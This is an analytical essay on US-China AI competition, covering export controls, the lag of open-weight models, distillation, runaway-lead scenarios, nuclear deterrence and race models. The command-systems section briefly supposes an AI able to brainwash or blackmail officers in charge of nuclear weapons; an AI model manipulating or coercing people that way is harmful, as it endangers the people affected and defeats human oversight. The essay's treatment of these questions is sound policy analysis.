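A ministry without access to newer models could go on translating documents with an old one for years, but it would have more trouble defending its networks against attackers who had them. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* reported that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export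 Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that Chinese companies objected that tight controls would slow innovation and lose them foreign users.

The draft rules that followed on 16 October 2026 were milder. They cover 23 AI technologies but exclude anything already public, and they simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivralry* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they would ban outright the export of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the revision is routine and not directed at any country. The draft also exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.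 Hosted Chinese models would thus be the easiest for foreigners to access, but Beijing could later cut off that access.

Users of open-weight models also need chips, data centres and trained staff, and Chinese companies sell the equipment and provide the training. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Malaysia hoped to gain independence by using Chinese technology, and in 2025 it announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips. It withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

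Sharma compares this with Ethiopia's telephone network. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered $1.5 billion to build it, without requiring the economic reforms that Western lenders wanted. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei, another Chinese company, to regain some. Americans feared that Huawei's equipment would let China spy on its users, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the Chinese state has done so through a Huawei backdoor. In Sharma's view, China gained power because customers had to keep returning to it as a supplier.

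Chinese AI is still much easier to replace than Chinese telephone equipment. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, a ministry can switch to an American model within months, and Southeast Asian developers deliberately build on both countries' models. By contrast, the approved cost of removing Chinese equipment from rural American networks reached $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. Chinese AI could become as hard to replace if a country's engineers, software and customised models all came to depend on one Chinese family of models and the chips designed for it.

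## The case that no lead in AI will last or prove decisive

The Chinese models that anyone can download are only a few months behind the best American ones. If followers can stay that close, a leader has little time to exploit its position. Sceptics of technological hegemony also doubt that a longer lead would help much, because it would not overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. If a lead is either short-lived or not decisive, a state that is falling behind has much less reason to attack before it is too late.

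### Inventing a technology and using it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from using a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it. Such technologies, which include electricity and computers, can help almost any industry, but only after firms have reorganised their work around them, which takes decades. The country that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers and gets the technology into ordinary firms gains the most, even if it doesn't have the best laboratories.

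In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, yet the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools through American factories and the colleges that trained mechanical engineers to use them. In the 1980s, Japan moved ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. It never did, and Ding attributes this to the wider use of computers in American business.

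Ding's evidence covers only three industrial revolutions, and Japan's stagnation after 1990 also owed much to a crash in property and share prices. His theory still allows for a long American lead, because he thinks China is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it. The theory does count against a sudden jump in power from a single invention, and slow shifts give rivals time to bargain.

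The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from getting people to adopt those products, and argue that different factors limit the speed of each stage. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned the whole factory, some 40 years after the first power stations opened. A hospital or an air force would likewise have to test an AI system, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, however capable the system was.

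This argument is mostly about how AI is adopted after it leaves the laboratory, so fast progress in the laboratory does not refute it. But some of the most important uses of AI hardly depend on wide adoption. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without asking a regulator or finding a customer. An intelligence agency's hacking unit is small and can also change its methods quickly. If a decisive advantage came from a few such places, slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, would not prevent it.

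### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend heavily on release dates. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grew daily after that. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its launch in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, so there is no clear trend.

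Most other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Two sources cover only cybersecurity: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, pooled 17 tests and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones.

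| What the source compares | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | About 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
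| Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The last two rows suggest that public tests make open-weight models look better than they are, perhaps because developers tune their models to questions they can see. Mozilla campaigns for open software and probably wants the gap to be small, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

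The followers have gained ground in cybersecurity, where AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Even a six-month lead gives little protection. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model in Barry's comparison, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that governments can no longer restrict such abilities to trustworthy users.

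However, a constant lag in months can hide a growing difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the follower can. If the length doubled every month, the same lag would mean tasks 21 times as long.

### How followers keep up

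Much of what makes models better is public. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public data of different years from 2019 to 2025. Better model designs and training methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7, and better data cut it by a factor of 12. Any competent laboratory could have had both gains. But these models were tiny by commercial standards, and the leading companies have become more secretive. Even among 16 notable models whose weights were given away, Mozilla found none that came with the full recipe for its training data, and better data produced the larger gain in Patel and Han's experiment.

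Theft is another way to catch up. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. Stealing a model's weights would be even more useful, because the thief would have the finished model. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, about the size of Amazon's Ergo, fit on an ordinary hard drive.

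Followers can also learn from a rival's model without breaking in. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic and OpenAI are still working on defences. *Podcast #21* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists new posts on distillation from Anthropic in October and from OpenAI in November.

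Distillation only works on a model that outsiders can use, so a company could prevent it by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling access. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) notes that closed developers may be able to train their models continually on feedback from live users, an advantage that does not require giving up that revenue. A developer whose model runs on other people's computers sees little of that feedback.

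### When AI does the research

Followers may have kept up only because people were still doing most of the research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", held by Aschenbrenner among others, in which AI speeds up its own development in an intelligence explosion, and even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up.

Suppose the leader takes 12 months to build its first new generation and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The follower makes the same progress three months later. After 12 months, the leader has finished one generation and the follower is three months from finishing its first. After 23¼ months, the leader has finished five and the follower two. The lag is still three months, but it now amounts to three generations.

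This conclusion depends on each generation taking half as long to develop as the last. But each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, and AI researchers, like human ones, have to wait for experiments to run. If those obstacles grew as fast as the AI improved, every generation would still take 12 months, and the follower would never be more than one generation behind. It could do even better by copying the leader's discoveries.

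Some recent evidence looks like the start of such a loop. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used these figures to calculate for the evaluation group METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

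The timing has a more ordinary explanation than a feedback loop. gw, a LessWrong user, points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The bend in the curve roughly coincides with the release of a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition together. A backlog like that would produce a burst of progress that ended once OpenAI had used it up.

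Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), looked at scores on capability tests instead. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit AI coding agents for the second speedup, but nobody credited them for the first, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Both companies may simply have learned to use large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers after pretraining, Anthropic later than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and also attributed it to reasoning models, which are the product of that training.

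Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. A sevenfold change in the slope therefore doesn't show how much faster the models' abilities are growing. Mowshowitz still expects progress to keep accelerating, and doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

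The public record also omits the leaders' best models. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and OpenAI's own figures include an unreleased model with a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2. The gap between American and Chinese companies' best models could therefore be well over three months. It could be smaller if Chinese companies are also holding models back, though they have far fewer chips to build and run them on.

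Believers in runaway leads have made at least one testable prediction. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors, which said that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later rounds of development. Released models show no sign of such a lead yet, but those later rounds have hardly begun.

### Do better algorithms help the leader or the follower?

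In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in ability. Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. About 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could perform that many operations in 90 days. On Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers alone had brought about 20 times the computing power of those chips into China by the end of 2025.

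Algorithms spread more easily than data centres because researchers can take ideas with them when they change jobs. This seems to favour countries trying to catch up. If good algorithms let a country train a leading model on a modest number of chips, the American advantage in chips matters less than it appears to.

But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running huge numbers of experiments, and AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, so its companies can test far more ideas. A shortage of chips could still make China slower to discover good algorithms, even if it no longer stops China from using them.

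Secrecy matters more than either chips or algorithms alone. American experiments will improve Chinese models almost as quickly as American ones if new methods leak within weeks. But if American companies can keep their best methods secret for a year or two, their advantage in chips will turn into an advantage in algorithms, and AI that does its own research would enlarge it.

If followers fell further behind over several rounds of releases, on tests with secret questions, that would be good evidence for a lasting lead. So would a second speed-up at OpenAI that a backlog couldn't explain. The sceptics would have a much better case if leaders automated most of their research and made distillation difficult, and followers still kept matching their released models within about six months. But that would be little evidence about models that companies never release.

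### What a decisive advantage would require

Amadori and colleagues explain how some people expect a state that got years ahead in AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The state would use its AI to design new weapons and automate the factories that make them, until it could disarm any opponent cheaply and with little risk. It could then forbid rival AI programmes and keep its position indefinitely. But against a rival with nuclear weapons, the state would have to reduce the retaliation it expected to a level its leaders would accept, and most leaders, in most disputes, would not accept the destruction of even one city.

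The number of warheads that an attacker should expect to arrive is

N × s × l × (1 − i)

where N is the number the victim starts with, s is the share that survives the first strike, l is the share of those that crews can still launch, and i is the chance that defences stop each one. Take 600 warheads, about what China had in 2025. If the first strike destroys 90% of them, 60 survive. If an attack on the command system prevents half of those from being launched and defences stop 90% of the rest, three still arrive.

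No single measure has to be perfect, then, but even three very good ones would still leave three cities destroyed. The attacker would also have to know these percentages before starting, and Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that it could not. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as planned on the first attempt, in an operation that nobody can rehearse against the real target. An AI could run simulations, but these would rest on guesses about the victim, and leaders would have no good way to check whether a high-confidence forecast was right.

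In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly argue that AI is unlikely to give any state a reliable way to escape retaliation, though states may fear that it will.

#### Submarines

Missile submarines survive because they are hard to find. AI could make them easier to find by combining faint traces from sonar, satellites and underwater drones. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by Austin Long and Brendan Green, describes how many Soviet missile submarines lost their concealment during the Cold War, when the US Navy tracked them. The Soviet Union responded by building quieter boats and keeping them close to home, where its own navy could guard them.

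Fearon expects similar responses to AI. If submarines did become easy to detect in the oceans, a country could put its missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships couldn't reach them. An attacker also has to find and destroy every submarine at nearly the same time. Overlooking even one would be a disaster for the attacker, since a single Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles.

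#### Mobile missiles

China, Russia and North Korea also carry missiles on trucks that can hide in tunnels and move along back roads. Allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks in 1991 without a confirmed kill. But sensors have improved greatly since then. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that precise weapons and constant surveillance had already made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. AI can search images far faster than analysts could in 2017.

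The defender can use AI as well. Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), on which Fearon draws, argues that decoys and other deceptions can make the search as hard as the defender likes, perhaps too hard for any computer. Commanders can also make decisions at random. No AI can work out the result of a coin toss in a closed room, so a crew that picks its launcher's route by coin toss leaves no pattern to learn.

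Decoys only help a country that has built them, and a poor country with a few dozen launchers and a small road network has fewer places to hide its launchers. AI-assisted searches therefore threaten North Korea more than they threaten China or Russia.

#### Missile defence

Suppose that 100 warheads survive and are launched, and that defences have an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. On average, one warhead would still get through. The chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 99% sure of stopping them all, the defences would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each one.

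Aschenbrenner thinks AI could achieve numbers like that through quantity, with robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If each interceptor had a 50% chance of success, firing ten at each warhead would stop any given warhead 99.9% of the time and all 100 about 91% of the time. Firing 20 at each would raise the chance of stopping all 100 to 99.99%.

This arithmetic is weak because it treats each shot as independent. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the other nineteen, and a software fault could disable all of them. If a shield works perfectly 99% of the time and fails completely the other 1%, the attacker should still expect to be hit by one warhead on average, but now has a 99% chance of escaping unharmed and a 1% chance of being hit by all 100. A reckless leader might take that risk, though nobody could be sure that the chance of failure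 was really 1%.

Defences against weaker missiles have a mixed record. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel reported that it and its partners stopped 99% of more than 300 drones and missiles. Nearly two-thirds of these were drones and cruise missiles, which are much slower than ballistic missiles. When Iran fired nearly 200 ballistic missiles that October, dozens got through.

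States can also evade missile defences. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, and weapons that enter orbit briefly so that they can approach from any direction. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. A desperate government might even smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, where interceptors would be no use against them. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs into the United States despite great efforts to stop them, and in 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack air bases.

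#### Command systems

An attacker might block the order to fire the missiles rather than attack the missiles themselves. Nuclear command systems depend on computers and radio links, and an AI much better at hacking than any human team could search them for weaknesses. Fearon proposes disconnecting these systems more thoroughly from other networks and protecting radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He also notes that any loss of communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim restored contact.

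The victim could also let local commanders fire if they lost contact with the capital. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter, to get launch orders through even if its leaders were dead. Such arrangements make an attack on the command system less attractive, but they increase the danger that a broken cable or a false alarm will start a nuclear war.

Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge. He doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in a world with such an AI. He is probably right, but this is a large concession, because an AI that could manipulate people that well would give its owner a decisive advantage even if it solved none of the military problems.

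### Time, and what nuclear weapons cannot protect

Nearly all of Fearon's countermeasures are plausible, but several would take years. A country that learned its submarines could be detected would need time to design and build quieter ones. During the Cold War both sides developed weapons at roughly human speed, so each usually had time to respond. Believers in an intelligence explosion expect the leader to compress decades of weapons research into a few years or less. Fearon replies that the leader would still need time to turn its designs into working forces. Many countermeasures, such as using decoys, cutting computer links or keeping more bombers in the air, are also quicker than building a continental missile shield.

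On balance, Fearon has the stronger argument about a planned attack on a large nuclear power, because the attacker needs nearly everything to work, while the victim needs only a few weapons to get through. His argument is weaker for small arsenals, and it doesn't apply directly to the great majority of countries, which have no nuclear weapons. Some of these have nuclear-armed allies, but the rest would have to rely on conventional defences, which a state far ahead in AI might well overcome.

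Nuclear weapons do not protect everything their owners value, either. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, which the stronger side usually won. With nuclear weapons, conflict is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of catastrophe, and the side that cares more may win despite being weaker. North Korea has less than a tenth the population of the United States and far fewer warheads, yet Washington has been unable to make it give up its weapons, because the Kim family cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing them.

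By the same logic, a threat to use nuclear weapons over a lost export market would not be believable. A state with far better AI could take a rival's customers, attract its allies and spy on its companies without giving the rival a reason to risk destruction. That would be hegemony, though it would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage as Amadori and colleagues define it.

Smaller improvements in an attacker's chances could also be destabilising. Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to plan a surprise attack just because AI has improved their odds. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike first. Being less sure of its deterrent than before can be enough for a government to put its forces on higher alert, even if it doesn't believe the deterrent has failed.

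Military exercises would provide some of the best evidence about who is right. Fearon's confidence would look misplaced if navies using AI could follow quiet submarines for weeks, or if interceptors stopped warheads hidden among realistic decoys in surprise tests. If cheap decoys kept fooling AI-assisted sensors in actual wars, that would support Fearon's view. Governments would keep most of these results secret, so outsiders may have to judge from what nuclear powers build. A rush to put missiles in lakes or bombs on the seabed would show that a government had become frightened, though its fear could be mistaken.

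## Whether dominance and denial set off arms races

A government that fears a rival's technology can start building its own long before it considers an attack. It might do so because the rival is dominant and it worries about how the rival will use its power. Denial, the rival's refusal to share or sell its technology, might lead the government to make what it can no longer buy, but could also keep it too weak to compete.

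### The American nuclear monopoly

Only the United States had nuclear weapons between July 1945 and August 1949, and it didn't have many. Official figures put the stockpile at two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

American dominance in atomic weapons accelerated a Soviet programme that already existed. Stalin had started a small atomic project during the war, after spies told him about British and American work. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme. The historian David Holloway reports in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin complained that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded on 29 August 1949, closely copied the Nagasaki bomb, whose design the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given to Soviet intelligence.

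The United States and Britain tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium by buying up the world's best ore, but this did not stop it from building an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build one, but Soviet geologists found enough ore in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

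The American nuclear buildup sped up most after the monopoly ended. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and by the end of 1953 the stockpile had reached almost 1,200 warheads. The Korean War and better production methods explain part of that growth, but losing the monopoly clearly frightened American leaders.

#### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, representing the American government, proposed that an international authority control uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would inspect all countries, and no member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once these controls were working.

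Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss enforcement. He also wanted to keep the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

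Baruch's plan would have made Moscow open its territory and stop its research while Washington still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have made Washington disarm before it could check that Moscow had stopped. Neither government trusted the other to keep its promises later, which is the commitment problem again. A better timetable might not have helped, because Stalin seems to have wanted a bomb whatever the United States offered. Some American officials also saw little need to compromise because they expected their monopoly to last many years.

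#### Why Washington did not attack

Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly while they had it. Groves wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. Such proposals continued after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. NSC 68, a government strategy paper from that April, had considered preventive war and rejected it.

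Moral revulsion was one reason, but the bomb's limits also mattered. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that even a successful attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. The United States lacked a decisive strategic advantage even though it was the only country with the bomb.

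#### How far AI resembles the bomb

Several features of this story apply to AI. The leader overestimated how long its lead would last, stolen designs helped the follower, and each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step towards an agreement.

AI competition differs greatly from the nuclear race, though. Governments wanted the bomb only for power and security, but a country has commercial reasons to build AI even if it fears nobody. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that most scholars therefore reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military uses of AI. American aircraft also detected radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days, whereas an AI training run leaves no such trace.

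Denying rivals the technology may work better with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could mine its own uranium once it knew where to look, but China would have to learn to build EUV lithography machines, which are used to make the most advanced chips.

### Giving up safety for speed

The Manhattan Project's scientists took risks because they thought they were in a race. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations made this seem very unlikely, but some unease remained until the first test. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb in 1939, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

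*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this kind of race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

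In the model's equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, one is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 1, meaning that each thinks the other's success is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing one just below 0.2. That would give the follower almost a 20% chance of success, whereas losing would give it nothing. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to its lead divided by enmity, here 0.3, at which point the follower has no reason to compete. The chance of disaster is then 70%.

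The next table shows how the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know, according to the paper's formulas. The figures are averages over all possible capabilities when μ is 1.5.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

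Every version of the race is safer when there is less enmity between teams, and in these cases adding competitors makes each one more dangerous. The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would let them win.

The model also shows why denying technology to a rival could make the race safer or more dangerous. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If export controls widened the lead to 0.4 but the rival's anger raised enmity to 0.8, safety would fall to 0.5 and the chance of disaster would rise to 50%. If the rise in enmity were small enough, the same controls would make the race safer. Nobody has measured the lead or the enmity for real states.

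#### When it helps to know where a rival stands

In that model the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck by letting the better performer win only with a certain probability, which depends on how decisive small differences are. If a small lead makes victory almost certain, states that discover they are close will abandon safety to get ahead. If luck matters more, neither side gains much by neglecting safety, and those that discover they are far apart will relax.

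Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races. With high enmity and the other values that Emery-Xu and colleagues use in their main example, it becomes more dangerous once a state that is 0.1 ahead in its score has about a 65% chance of winning. This gives some support to Kreps's argument for openness about AI, unless a small lead in AI would decide the race.

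Their historical examples are less convincing than their mathematics. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and Washington hurried to catch up. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, when the United States had about 40. The false belief helps explain those first 40, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, after it knew it was ahead. Domestic politics and plans already under way probably explain that buildup better than fear of being behind.

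#### Newer models

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between racing to superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make it safe. The outcome depends mainly on *C*, the harm from a catastrophe divided by the gain from winning safely.

In a simplified case, two equally capable states care only about winning and avoiding catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −*C*. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, for an expected value of 0.5. If one breaks the pause and is then sure to get there first, it faces a 15% risk of catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.85 − 0.15*C*. This is more than 0.5 when *C* is below about 2.3, so both states race. Above 2.3, each prefers to keep the pause as long as the other does. But if its rival races anyway, a state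 already faces the 15% risk, so it has reason to try to win.

When Roussel and colleagues let one state lead, they also found that a leader that fears catastrophe may pause, while the follower keeps racing because it sees the pause as its chance to overtake. A big lead can therefore make only the leader more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a more optimistic view of followers. In its model, if hostility is only moderate or the follower is weak, the follower does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

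Hiding capabilities might make a race safer, but a pause is harder to keep when competitors cannot tell whether the others have stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that share the risk of a disaster. When that risk is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop if, and only if, its rivals stop. If companies cannot reliably see whether their rivals have stopped, they enter a war of attrition in which each carries on, hoping that the others will give up first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar finding by Fudenberg and Koh, that hidden capabilities make it harder for competitors to keep to a slower pace.

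In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The maximum risk to an unsafe player was 10%, 60% or 90%. Appetite for risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which also depended on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. The experiment is a weak guide to how a state would behave, because officials answer to voters, generals and party committees, but it makes fear of falling behind a plausible cause of recklessness.

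### Four years of chip controls

American controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a real test of denial. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that they restrict chips in order to slow China's progress towards very advanced AI, which needs enormous computing power. Washington has changed the rules repeatedly.

| Date | American measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that exceed limits on both processing power and the speed of links to other chips, and for advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia made versions for China with slower links, the A800 and H800 |
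| October 2023 | No more exemption for chips with slow links, which stopped sales of the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the H20, with much less processing power but fast memory |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Nvidia's H20 sales to China stopped |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
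| December 2025 | President Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200, with 25% going to the government | Beijing initially held up imports |
| November 2026 | Licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Too recent to judge |

The 2025 reversals had more to do with money and trade talks than with a settled theory of denial. Nvidia expected the April rule to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter, according to a report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Rendall and colleagues take the later loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either.

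The November 2026 rule, described by the law firm Morrison Foerster, closes a large gap in the earlier controls. Those controls limited Chinese companies' chip imports more than their chip use, because the companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

#### What the controls delayed

Export controls have most clearly held back Chinese chipmaking. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, and half that of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would therefore be about 4% of Nvidia's. Even if every Huawei chip were as good as its best, the year's production would equal about 750,000 H100s, not much more than Epoch AI's central estimate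 of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

Denial of equipment explains much of this gap. Without the best lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot fit as many transistors onto a chip as TSMC. Somala and Bye do not expect China to produce such machines until after 2030, and think Huawei will stay about four years behind until then. The fuller report from Epoch AI forecasts that a shortage of advanced memory, which Washington restricted in December 2024, will ease by 2030, and that weak chips would then become the main obstacle.

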